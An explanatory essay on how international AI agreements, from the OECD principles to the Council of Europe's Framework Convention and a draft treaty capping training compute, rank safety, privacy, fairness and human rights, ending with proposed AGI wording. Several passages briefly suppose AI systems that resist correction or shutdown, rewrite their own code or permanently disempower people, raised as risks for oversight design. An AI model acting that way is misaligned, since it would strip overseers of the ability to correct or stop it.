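# Ordering values such as safety, fairness and human rights in international AI agreements

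## What ordering values means and where the question came from

International agreements on artificial intelligence commit governments to several values, including safety, human rights and fairness. These values can conflict, and ordering them means setting a rule for which takes priority. Researchers and negotiators have begun to ask what such a rule should look like in an agreement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. No binding treaty on AGI exists, so the question has mostly come up in draft treaties and expert studies. The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank, put it directly to a group of AI researchers, executives and commentators for its report *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023).

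### A conflict over training data

If states agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, somebody has to check compliance, which is hard to do from outside a data centre. A government could split one large training run across several ordinary-looking sites, or disguise training as routine use of a finished model. Inspectors with closer access would catch more of this, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such access "introduces privacy and security concerns".

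*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that illustrates those concerns, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers were using to train near-frontier models in August 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a government would have to report the plan in advance and give an international technical body supervised access to all the training data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that the data may include health records, bank data under secrecy laws, trade secrets and classified material. They therefore require a log of who looks at which data, forbid unauthorised disclosure and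 bar inspectors from carrying storage devices out of the building.

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a diagnostic model of that size on patient files, in a country whose privacy law forbids foreign officials to read them. The government offers the inspectors a sample with the names removed. Article IV of the draft leaves the technical body to decide whether this access is sufficient, with no rule for weighing the patients' privacy against the inspectors' need to see the files. If the body finds the access insufficient, it has discretion to refuse the training run. It may also exempt medical projects that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China can each veto either decision.

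The text therefore implies an order of values, although it never states one. Verification comes first, privacy limits how inspections are done, and one official and two governments decide on exceptions. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be far worse. Readers may well agree, but a government that signed the text while ranking privacy higher would discover the disagreement only when the technical body first refused it a training run.

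Better engineering could reduce this conflict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that would let inspectors confirm a claim about a training run without reading the underlying data. The methods are meant to protect, among other things, the privacy of the people in AI datasets. Many of the technologies it describes do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Political opposition may also arise before they are ready. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

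### Values, principles and the force of an agreement

A value is something worth protecting, such as safety or privacy. A principle is a written commitment to a value in an agreement. An ordering is any rule that determines which value gives way when two conflict. One kind is a full ranking from first to last. An agreement might instead set a minimum level of privacy that nobody may trade away and leave everything above it open to bargaining. If an agreement hands the choice to an official, as the draft treaty does, there is still an ordering, but it isn't written in the text.

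How much the ordering matters depends on the kind of agreement. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, while a recommendation records what governments think they ought to do. UNESCO (2022) calls its recommendation on the ethics of AI a "standard-setting instrument". Countries do incorporate such texts into their laws, but a government that ignores one risks little beyond criticism. A recommendation can easily list conflicting principles side by side because no inspector will have to choose between them. This is harder in a treaty with inspectors. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 is a binding treaty on AI, though not on AGI in particular.

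### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) causes trouble for anyone drafting a treaty because definitions of it differ. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that an earlier author had already used it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which recounts this history, reports that it is still unclear how to measure general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using tests in ten domains such as memory and reasoning. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The Millennium Project's study instead defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems at least as well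 as humans do.

An AI that matched an educated adult in all ten domains but could not alter its own code would be AGI under the first definition but not the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats such cases as typical and concludes that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the dispute, because people who agree about a system's abilities still disagree about whether to call it AGI. If a treaty ranked safety above other values only for AGI, a developer could avoid the rule by disputing that its system is AGI.

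Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the computation used in training. Under their draft, anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, whatever the developer calls the project. They would have preferred to regulate capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. However, a harmless model, such as a hospital's diagnostic software, can also exceed the limits and become part of a dispute about human extinction.

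### Two meanings of safety, two of fairness

"Safety first" is an incomplete ordering unless it specifies which kind of safety. Product safety concerns the harm a system does when it works badly, such as when a medical model misreads a scan or a car brakes too late. Catastrophic safety means protection against mass death or permanent loss of human control. Scher and colleagues also distinguish between large-scale dangers. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars or bioweapons, but could not recover if AI systems permanently disempowered people.

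Someone might reasonably let catastrophic safety override medical privacy but not let product safety do so. If an agreement's text refers only to "safety", a government can cite the urgency of preventing catastrophe to justify an ordinary inspection. Conversely, a ministry might certify that a model is safe because it rarely gives wrong answers, without testing whether it helps people build weapons.

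Fairness is similarly ambiguous. Fairness between people means that AI treats individuals equally, so that a model does not turn down loan applicants because of their ethnicity. Fairness between states means that countries get a just share of AI's benefits and burdens, of access to it, and of the say in its rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the second sense at least partly in mind when he called for a global conversation about how to distribute AI's benefits and share access to it fairly, in a statement collected by the Millennium Project. Baker and colleagues include in their list of possible treaty rules a duty to give other countries access to a developer's best model. A state could provide one kind of fairness without the other, by sharing a model that discriminates against half its users or by keeping an unbiased model at home.

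### GPAI and the OECD

The Millennium Project started from the values of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which are based on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that mostly represents wealthy countries. In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding recommendation and the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI a year later, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) took its values from the OECD's text. The OECD also hosted GPAI's secretariat, under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a new one, according to the OECD (2024).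 In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, GPAI (2024) announced an integrated partnership in which all OECD and GPAI countries take part on an equal footing, under GPAI's name and on the basis of the OECD's recommendation. The partnership began with 44 countries and, the OECD reports, reached 46 in February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined. In practice, therefore, anything missing from "GPAI's principles" is also missing from the OECD's.

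### The Millennium Project's question

Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, raised the question of ordering values in print soon after the project launched the study in December 2022. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he asked which "combination or hierarchy of values" would be the most acceptable basis for treaties. He published the paper in February 2023 under contract to the European Commission, according to the project's page on the study, *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023).

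The project's steering committee drew up the study's own list of questions, two of which are on the subject. Question 4 was which values AGI requires beyond those that GPAI and others had already identified. Question 5, on order, began, "If a hierarchy of values becomes necessary for international treaties and a governance system ..." Question 5 was about what ought to come first, whereas Glenn's paper was about what states would accept. A value can deserve first place and still have no chance of getting it in a negotiation. Because the question began with "if", nobody had to say whether a treaty needs a hierarchy at all.

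These were two of 22 questions. The committee chose 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia, and invited them to answer whichever questions they liked. Some gave interviews and some wrote replies. For others, including Altman, the team collected statements from blogs and videos. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for the work.

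The Millennium Project printed seven answers under Question 5. Goertzel, by then running the decentralised AI platform SingularityNET, put compassion first, as the value from which people can derive the others case by case. He added that government resolutions on AI ethics would probably have no effect. An anonymous retired OECD expert on existential risk wanted the whole system to give overriding priority to avoiding human extinction. Javier Del Ser (Juan in the report), of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, named fundamental human rights, ethical principles and auditability or accountability. David Kelley of AGI Lab named freedom and an absence of government regulation.

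The remaining three did not really name a value. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science asked for AI decisions that people can at least partly explain and a "red button" to stop the system, arguing that other values are too subjective. Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer and Google vice president, wanted a hierarchy of risks, since a mistake by a medical AI matters more than one by an entertainment AI. Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, proposed new agreements with enforcement powers and a division under the UN Security Council to deal with the threats.

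The dispute over the hospital's patient files is a test of these answers. Under Kelley's, there would be no inspectors and so no dispute. The former OECD expert would presumably let the inspectors in if the training run added to the risk of extinction, but the two sides could still argue about whether a diagnostic model does. Both sides could appeal to compassion, either for the patients whose secrets are at stake or for everyone a dangerous AI might hurt. An inspector can test a red button, but that doesn't help decide who may read a medical record. Cerf's hierarchy of risks would bring closer scrutiny to a medical model, but somebody would still have to compare the risk of a wrong diagnosis with the risk of exposure, which is a judgment about values. Del Ser's answer has the most interesting problem, because it puts the two things in conflict, human rights and auditability, together on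 the top level.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Seven of the 55 people, about one in eight, chose to answer Question 5, so their answers, including one naming extinction and one naming compassion, should not be counted as votes. A missing answer also reveals little, because the team gathered some people's remarks from the internet, and those people may never have seen the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no entry under Question 5, but he probably had a priority in mind, since he says elsewhere in the report that AI developers should stop. One of the seven, Werbos, also belonged to the project's own AGI team.

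More seriously, the seven include none of the six people among the 55 who worked for Chinese companies, universities or institutes, although any agreement on the most advanced AI would need China's signature. They also include no diplomats or treaty lawyers, who would have to write down an order of values.

The answers do show that informed people, when asked for a top priority, differ on whether it should be a value, a technical feature, a method for comparing risks or an institution. That is useful to know before a negotiation starts. It also fits the project's aim for this phase, which was to "get all the AGI issues on the table", as the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) puts it.

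That later report covers the study's second phase, which had a much larger panel, with 229 people giving at least one answer in November and December 2023. The organisers asked the panel to rate rules and models of governance rather than test the seven answers. The highest-rated design concept for a UN agency on AGI was a way to switch off an AGI that violates its operating rules. It resembles the anonymous Russian academician's red button, and 70 percent of respondents rated it 9 or 10 out of 10. On values, the Millennium Project recommended that governments make sure AI systems align with "established values", such as those of UNESCO, the OECD, GPAI and two technical standards bodies, but it did not recommend what to do when those values conflict.

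The hierarchy question then seems to have dropped out. Glenn (2025) turned the study into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, with 21 chapters, one for each question except Question 5. Chapter 5 instead covers alignment, which had been Question 6, and the other questions stay in their original order. The publisher still advertises 22 questions, and so does Glenn in an article for the Club of Rome, *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which adds that Anthropic's model Claude answered the same 22. Glenn may have folded the seven answers into the chapter on additional values, but this isn't clear from the chapter titles.

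The question still needs an answer. Glenn has since chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the Club of Rome article, Glenn calls for a UN framework convention that would manage the risks of AGI and ensure "equitable global benefit distribution". A country that wants access to the most capable models but is told that sharing them would be too dangerous will want to know which aim comes first.

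## What existing agreements say when values conflict

Governments have endorsed several agreements on AI that list safety, human rights and fairness together. These agreements mostly contain no provision that would settle a dispute such as the one over the hospital group whose patient files foreign inspectors want to see, and they differ in who has to decide instead. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only binding treaty among them, does settle some conflicts in advance through its exemptions, where few people would look for a ranking of values.

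### The OECD: five principles to consider "as a whole"

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

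In the sentence before the list, the OECD's members describe the principles as "complementary" and add that they "should be considered as a whole". The numbering, which puts growth first and safety fourth, is therefore not a ranking.

"Complementary" means that each principle supports the others. This is often true, since a company is easier to hold accountable for a system that outsiders can understand. Even when the principles conflict, the clause prevents anyone from citing one as a reason to ignore the rest. The hospital's government could not refuse an inspection by citing privacy alone, nor could the inspectors insist on one by citing safety alone. Both sides would have to consider both principles, but they would still have no rule for choosing between them.

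The list also doesn't separate the values a treaty would need to rank. Fairness and privacy sit inside the human rights principle, and the accountability principle lists "human rights including safety, security, and privacy" among the risks. Read literally, this makes safety a human right, so a rule that put human rights first would not settle whether safety or privacy comes first.

The OECD's members did choose between free expression and the fight against misinformation. Since the 2024 revision of their AI principles, companies and other "AI actors" should address misinformation "while respecting freedom of expression", and the safety principle attaches the same condition to measures that protect the integrity of information. A company therefore could not justify violating free expression by showing that it had reduced misinformation. The members could presumably have written similar clauses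 for other pairs of values, but they mostly used qualifiers instead. For example, developers should explain a system's output "where feasible and useful", and systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. Whoever builds or runs the system largely decides what counts as unreasonable, because the principles address AI actors directly and no government has a legal duty to check.

### UNESCO: a procedure for tensions

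In UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, member states acknowledged more openly that the values and principles it lists may conflict in practice. They agreed that whoever faces such a conflict should assess it in context, taking account of proportionality and complying with human rights. Any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, which roughly means that it must achieve something legitimate and do no more harm than good. The recommendation also advises consulting the people concerned and assessing the likely impact.

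This gives human rights a special position, because anyone who wants to limit a right has to justify it, and no such formal test applies to accepting a little less transparency or sustainability. In the hospital dispute, the patients' privacy would prevail unless the inspectors showed that they needed the complete files and that a sample with the names removed would not be enough.

The procedure works less well when both sides can appeal to rights. If the inspectors argue that an unchecked model could kill people, they are appealing to the right to life, and the presumption in favour of rights no longer favours either side. The recommendation also does not specify who should make the assessment. However, UNESCO's members agreed that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance in any context, so these uses need no assessment.

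### The G7 and the United Nations

The G7's code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, which came out of its Hiroshima process in October 2023, uses the word "prioritize" both for research on safety and societal risks and for building systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education. A company with only one team to assign cannot tell from the code which of these should come first. The code comes closer to an ordering where it describes some systems as unacceptable, including those that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This resembles a minimum that nobody may trade away, but the companies themselves judge which risks are substantial.

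In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states describe their guiding principles as mutually reinforcing, much as the OECD calls its own "complementary", and give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, considers the Compact soft law that carries some weight but has no means of enforcement. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) is mainly a study of the Framework Convention, whose wording has legal consequences.

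### The Framework Convention's object and principles

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that looks after the European Convention on Human Rights. It opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty's aim, under Article 1, is that activities in the life of an AI system be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024).

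The treaty appears to place three values above others, including safety and a fair distribution of AI's benefits among countries. It does not rank the three against each other, and its preamble calls them "inherently interwoven". If an elected parliament votes for a surveillance system that violates privacy, lawyers will have to turn to the country's constitution or older human rights treaties to resolve the conflict.

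Articles 7 to 13 of the treaty contain seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy; transparency and oversight; accountability and responsibility; equality and non-discrimination; privacy and personal data protection; reliability; and safe innovation. Dignity comes first because all parties recognise it as the basis of human rights, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The drafters did not present the rest of the sequence as a ranking.

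The treaty's verbs are more revealing than the order of its principles. Each party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that privacy is protected, but "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" reliability. For safe innovation, each party "is called upon" to set up places for supervised testing, again "as appropriate". Since the explanatory report treats the safety of AI systems as part of reliability, a government has a firmer duty to protect privacy than to make sure that systems are safe. The drafters may not have meant this as a ranking, but a lawyer could use it as one. The explanatory report also says that developers should "prioritise security and safety throughout the entire lifecycle", though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

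All this concerns product safety, and the treaty has no article on preventing catastrophes. To invoke it against one, a government would have to describe the catastrophe as a threat to the right to life or to democracy, which is possible but indirect.

When the principles conflict, it "falls on Parties", according to the explanatory report, to decide how to balance competing interests in each field while protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The report discusses transparency in a separate paragraph because disclosing how a system works can expose personal data, trade secrets or matters of national security. Parties have to "strike a proper balance" between transparency and these interests, but the report does not say how to weigh or rank them.

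The balancing does have a lower limit. Under Article 21, nobody may read the Convention as reducing human rights that a party already guarantees in its own law or under another treaty. This limit varies by country, because the Convention creates no new human rights and its parties have accepted different human rights treaties. For example, Norway is subject to the European Court of Human Rights, but Canada is not. Two governments could therefore balance values differently for the same AI system and both comply with the Convention.

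### Ranking by exemption

The treaty's clearest choices between values are in Article 3, which defines its scope. An exemption gives one value priority over another without anyone having to compare them. Article 3 makes special arrangements for national security, defence, research and private companies.

A party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

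The Convention covers ordinary law enforcement. If the police run face-recognition software over a crowd to look for burglars, the government has to assess the risks to human rights, provide for independent oversight and, if the effect on people's rights is significant, give them a way to complain. If an intelligence service runs the same software over the same crowd to look for spies, the government has none of these duties under the Convention, even though the people in the crowd lose the same privacy. Older human rights law still requires the surveillance to be lawful and, generally, necessary and proportionate.

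The exemption therefore ranks security above the treaty's new safeguards for human rights, but not above human rights in general. This is a strict rank, meaning that the higher value always wins, because even a small security interest is enough to remove the safeguards, however much the people affected lose. The treaty also has no court to decide whether an interest really concerns national security. Governments that disagree have to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the future Conference of the Parties, where they will meet, can only recommend an interpretation.

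Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". This overstates the exemption slightly, partly because the paper misquotes the clause as covering "national interests", which could include almost anything a government cares about. The adopted text reads "national security interests", and according to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

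The treaty excludes defence, and this clause contains no reminder about human rights. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from its work, so the exclusion may reflect the limits of the organisation's mandate more than a judgment about values. Even so, an AGI treaty that borrowed the clause would not cover military AI, which poses some of the gravest dangers.

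The research exemption would probably matter most for AGI. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that keeps its most capable model in-house could argue that it has not made the model available, and a regulator would have to reply that the tests put rights at risk. The hospital's diagnostic model would also start out exempt, but training it on real patient files arguably interferes with privacy, so the treaty would apply. In effect, freedom to do research takes priority over the treaty's precautions until someone can point to a possible interference.

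The treaty applies in full to private companies when they act for public authorities. For companies' other activities, a government must still "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose, but it may choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. How far the treaty's rights come before a company's commercial freedom therefore depends on the country.

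The declarations so far differ. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. In late October 2026, the database showed no declaration from the other 18 signatories.

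### Bans and innovation

Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This doesn't guarantee that those values override others, because each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and even then it may choose something milder than a ban. The explanatory report recommends bans only for unacceptable risks, and only after a government has considered whether it could reduce the risk in another way. It also recommends regular reviews so that governments can lift bans. Since the duty is only to assess the need for such measures, two countries could carry it out conscientiously and end up with opposite rules.

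The article also covers only "uses" of AI, so a moratorium on training a model, which Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty on superintelligence, would be hard to base on it.

Innovation ranks lower, at least in the treaty's text. Article 13 encourages governments to set up controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test systems under official supervision. These are meant to foster innovation "while avoiding adverse impacts" on the three values at the top of the treaty. Like the OECD's clause on free expression, the article promotes one value within limits set by another. Governments can decide how to organise the testing but, according to the explanatory report, not whether to avoid these impacts. The research exemption is more favourable to innovation and does not require a sandbox.

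### Who gave up what

The exemptions reflect what the negotiating governments could accept at home. Hoxtell reconstructs the negotiations from seven interviews: one government participant, two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, an AI expert, and one representative each of the European Commission, civil society and business. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. As an observer at the Council of Europe, the US had no vote, but most of the negotiating governments wanted it to sign.

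The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default but let governments opt out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because the Biden administration had no authority from Congress to go further. Canada, Japan and the UK supported them. The Americans largely won, but in return the Commission secured a requirement that each government declare how it will deal with private companies. Hoxtell summarises the outcome as a choice of "whether and how" to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. That understates the treaty, since Article 3 still requires every party to address the risks.

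The positions were reversed on national security, and this time the Americans gave way. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services (Hoxtell's source for this motive is the civil society representative). The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree. These governments had just insisted on a similar national security exemption in the EU's AI Act, and the proposal for the EU to conclude the treaty, as EU Monitor reproduces it, describes national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State".

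The research exemption caused less trouble. Civil society groups asked for firm obligations from the earliest design stage, and governments of most persuasions resisted because they feared this would harm innovation. Companies hardly needed to lobby. They realised early that the treaty would impose little on them directly, and their attendance fell after the July 2023 draft.

Civil society groups lost most of these arguments. They had wanted some uses banned outright and international human rights law to take precedence over national discretion, which would have been an explicit ordering. Governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. The groups did win the duty to assess impacts on human rights in Article 16 and the human rights language in the national security clause. Without that language, the security exemption would be much like the one for defence.

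Seven interviews are not many, and they are hard to check against the official record. Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, writes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the drafting sessions were confidential and that the published plenary papers do not show what each state wanted. But the successive drafts are public, and Stoyanova finds that protection weakened across them, especially when the drafters decided to regulate private companies only indirectly. This supports Hoxtell's account of the result, though not of everyone's motives.

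At least one change during drafting favoured human rights. The preamble of an early Council of Europe draft combined respect for human rights with "taking into due account various economic, security and other interests", but the adopted preamble has no such phrase. A government therefore cannot cite the preamble as permission to trade rights against economic interests, although the explanatory report still mentions competing interests.

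### Signed but not in force

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Fifteen member states have signed in their own names, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Because of a waiting period of at least three months, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027 even if all four remaining ratifications came in December 2026.

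Some websites misreport the treaty's status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says that the UK, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch record shows that the UK and Norway have signed but not ratified, and it has no separate entry for France, on whose behalf the EU signed.

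A signature still has some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a state that has signed must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026). It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for AI rules based on human rights. Portfolio suggests that some governments hesitate because ratification takes work domestically, and because the Conference of the Parties would start to interpret the treaty and monitor how they carry it out. If so, they may not want to lose the discretion the text now gives them over competing values.

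### Is it a mistake not to rank?

Side by side, the five agreements look like this:

| Agreement | Legal force | Rule when values conflict | Who decides | Order it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Non-binding | Consider all five principles as a whole | Mostly the companies and others who build or run AI | Free expression limits action against misinformation |
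| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Non-binding | Assess the context, with proportionality and in compliance with human rights | Not specified | Human rights prevail unless a limit passes the test |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Voluntary | None | Developers | No systems that pose substantial risks |
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Non-binding | None | Governments | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Binding once in force | Each party strikes its own balance, without reducing existing human rights | Each party | National security and defence outrank the treaty's safeguards; human rights limit innovation |

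There are reasonable arguments for leaving the order open. Before the negotiations, a committee of the Council of Europe compared a detailed convention with a looser framework convention. Stoyanova reports that it saw three reasons to favor the looser kind: detailed obligations for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves to a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Broad principles may also last longer. Hoxtell compares the AI treaty with the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which has remained relevant for decades because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies.

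An open text need not lead to arbitrary decisions. Judges have long experience of weighing rights against other interests, and Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, since the treaty's principles can guide courts as they apply human rights law to AI. On this view, judges who know the facts would work out an order case by case, and a ranking fixed in 2024 would only have hindered them.

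This defence is strongest for the cases the drafters mainly had in mind, such as a welfare office that uses a biased system. The people harmed live under the government that set the rules, and they can go to court. The defence is much weaker for the most advanced AI. If one country decides that its developers' freedom outweighs a small risk of catastrophe, people in other countries also bear that risk, with no say in the decision and often no court to turn to. A clause that lets each party strike its own balance therefore gives the least guidance in the cases where governments most need a common answer. Even for ordinary systems, Opinio Juris warns that the vague duty on private companies undermines legal certainty, which is serious because these companies develop and deploy so much of the technology.

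The other argument for openness is that it attracts more countries. This holds for the non-binding texts. By Hoxtell's count, all 38 OECD members, ten other states and the EU had adopted the OECD's principles by 2024, and UNESCO's recommendation applies to 194 countries. The Framework Convention is a harder test of the argument, because its supporters gave up substance to gain members. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states, along with the Commission, put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious one because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway.

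The flexible text did attract 21signatories, including every member of the G7, according to a Council of Europe leaflet, though France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. Two years after the treaty opened for signature, only one party had ratified it. A stricter text might have done no better and would probably have lost the Americans at the start, so the slow pace doesn't prove that flexibility was a mistake. But Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration. If it doesn't, the Europeans will have given up automatic coverage of private companies for an American signature that does not bind the United States to the treaty.

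## Extending the OECD and GPAI principles to artificial general intelligence

In the paper that raised the idea of a hierarchy of values for AGI treaties, Glenn complained that governments, the EU, the OECD and UNESCO had worked out values for narrow AI, which serves limited purposes, but few people had considered what AGI would need from the start. This is only partly true of the OECD's principles, on which GPAI also rests. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers any level of autonomy and, since November 2023, systems that keep adapting after deployment. AGI would fit this definition, so the principles would apply to the first AGI without amendment. But they would apply badly, because the drafters assumed several things about people and machines that may not stay true.

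### What the drafters took for granted

The first OECD principle is about growth and well-being, and its first example of a good outcome is "augmenting human capabilities". This treats AI as a tool that makes people more productive, so they benefit mainly by working with it. The OECD likewise advises governments to train workers, support those who lose their jobs and help them find new opportunities. It also advises them to aim to share AI's benefits broadly and fairly, but does so in a passage about work. If AI outperforms people at most jobs, retraining won't help much, and the principle would need to cover how people share in gains they did not help to produce.

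The second principle, on human rights and fairness, places its duties on "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's life, and not on autonomous agents. This is a strength, since a company cannot blame its software. But people can only respect rights in decisions that they make or supervise, and the principle's safeguard is a "capacity for human agency and oversight". A benefits officer can check a model's ruling on a single claim, but if an AGI runs the whole benefits system faster and better than the staff could, the officer's approval gives little protection. The safeguard in the 2019 text was a capacity for "human determination", which was arguably stronger, because someone can oversee a decision without making it.

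Under the third principle, developers and operators should tell people when they are dealing with an AI, what it can do and how it reached its output. The first duty carries over to AGI unchanged. Developers can meet the other two only if they know the answers themselves. The 2024 revision loosened the duty to explain. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by a system were meant to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. They should still get enough information to challenge it, but AI actors now have to explain the factors and logic plainly only "where feasible and useful". This lets them explain less when a system is hard to understand.

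Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started from the fourth principle, on safety, when he answered Question 4 of the Millennium Project's study, on additional values for AGI. He thinks the principle is a good basis for guiding AGI if governments take it literally and enforce it strictly. Its weakness is that it requires systems to "function appropriately" and nobody has defined what that means. Russell would make the realisation of humans' preferred future an AGI's only objective, and would keep the AGI uncertain about what that future is. He argues that a system unsure of what people want will ask permission before doing anything potentially harmful and will let them switch it off. This works well for one person and one machine, but when people disagree about the future, their preferences contain the same conflicts of value that a treaty would have to settle.

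The safety principle also covers "foreseeable use or misuse", which is a weak test for a machine that can devise strategies nobody has thought of. Javier Del Ser made a similar point about the EU's AI Act, arguing that regulators would struggle to define all the critical scenarios for AGI in advance. In practice, governments have read the principle as being about products. In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) gives only one kind of example of laws against unreasonable safety risks, the rules for self-driving cars in six countries. One advantage over the Framework Convention is that the principle applies throughout a system's life, which by the OECD's definition includes building and testing a model, so a company could not escape it by keeping an AGI in-house.

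Under the fifth principle, AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles, and should keep records and manage risks at every stage. This assumes that investigators can trace harm to somebody's role, which becomes difficult if a system rewrites its own code or if agents from several companies interact. Actors are also mostly held accountable after the harm has happened, which is no use if the harm is a permanent loss of control.

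Every principle except the first also has problematic qualifiers, such as "as appropriate" and "consistent with the state of the art". These are sensible for ordinary software because they avoid demanding the impossible. But under them an AGI developer would be exempt in the worst case, when the state of the art offers no way to oversee the system. Russell would reverse the burden of proof. If it proves too difficult to show that a type of AI will stay safe, he would have governments permit only types that somebody can show will stay safe, such as systems that only answer yes or no.

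The wording below applies that reversal and would close most of the gaps:

| Principle | Wording to add for AGI |
|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | Where AI replaces human work, governments ensure that people share in the gains whether or not they have a job. |
| Human rights and fairness | People keep the final decision on the use of force, on personal liberty and on any extension of a system's own powers. Oversight counts only if the overseers can detect and reverse a bad decision in practice. |
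| Transparency | Developers disclose what they do not know about a system's abilities. Nobody uses a system for decisions about people that no one can explain. |
| Safety | A system functions appropriately if it stays within limits that people set, asks before any step that could cause serious harm and does not resist correction or shutdown. Developers who cannot show this do not deploy it. |
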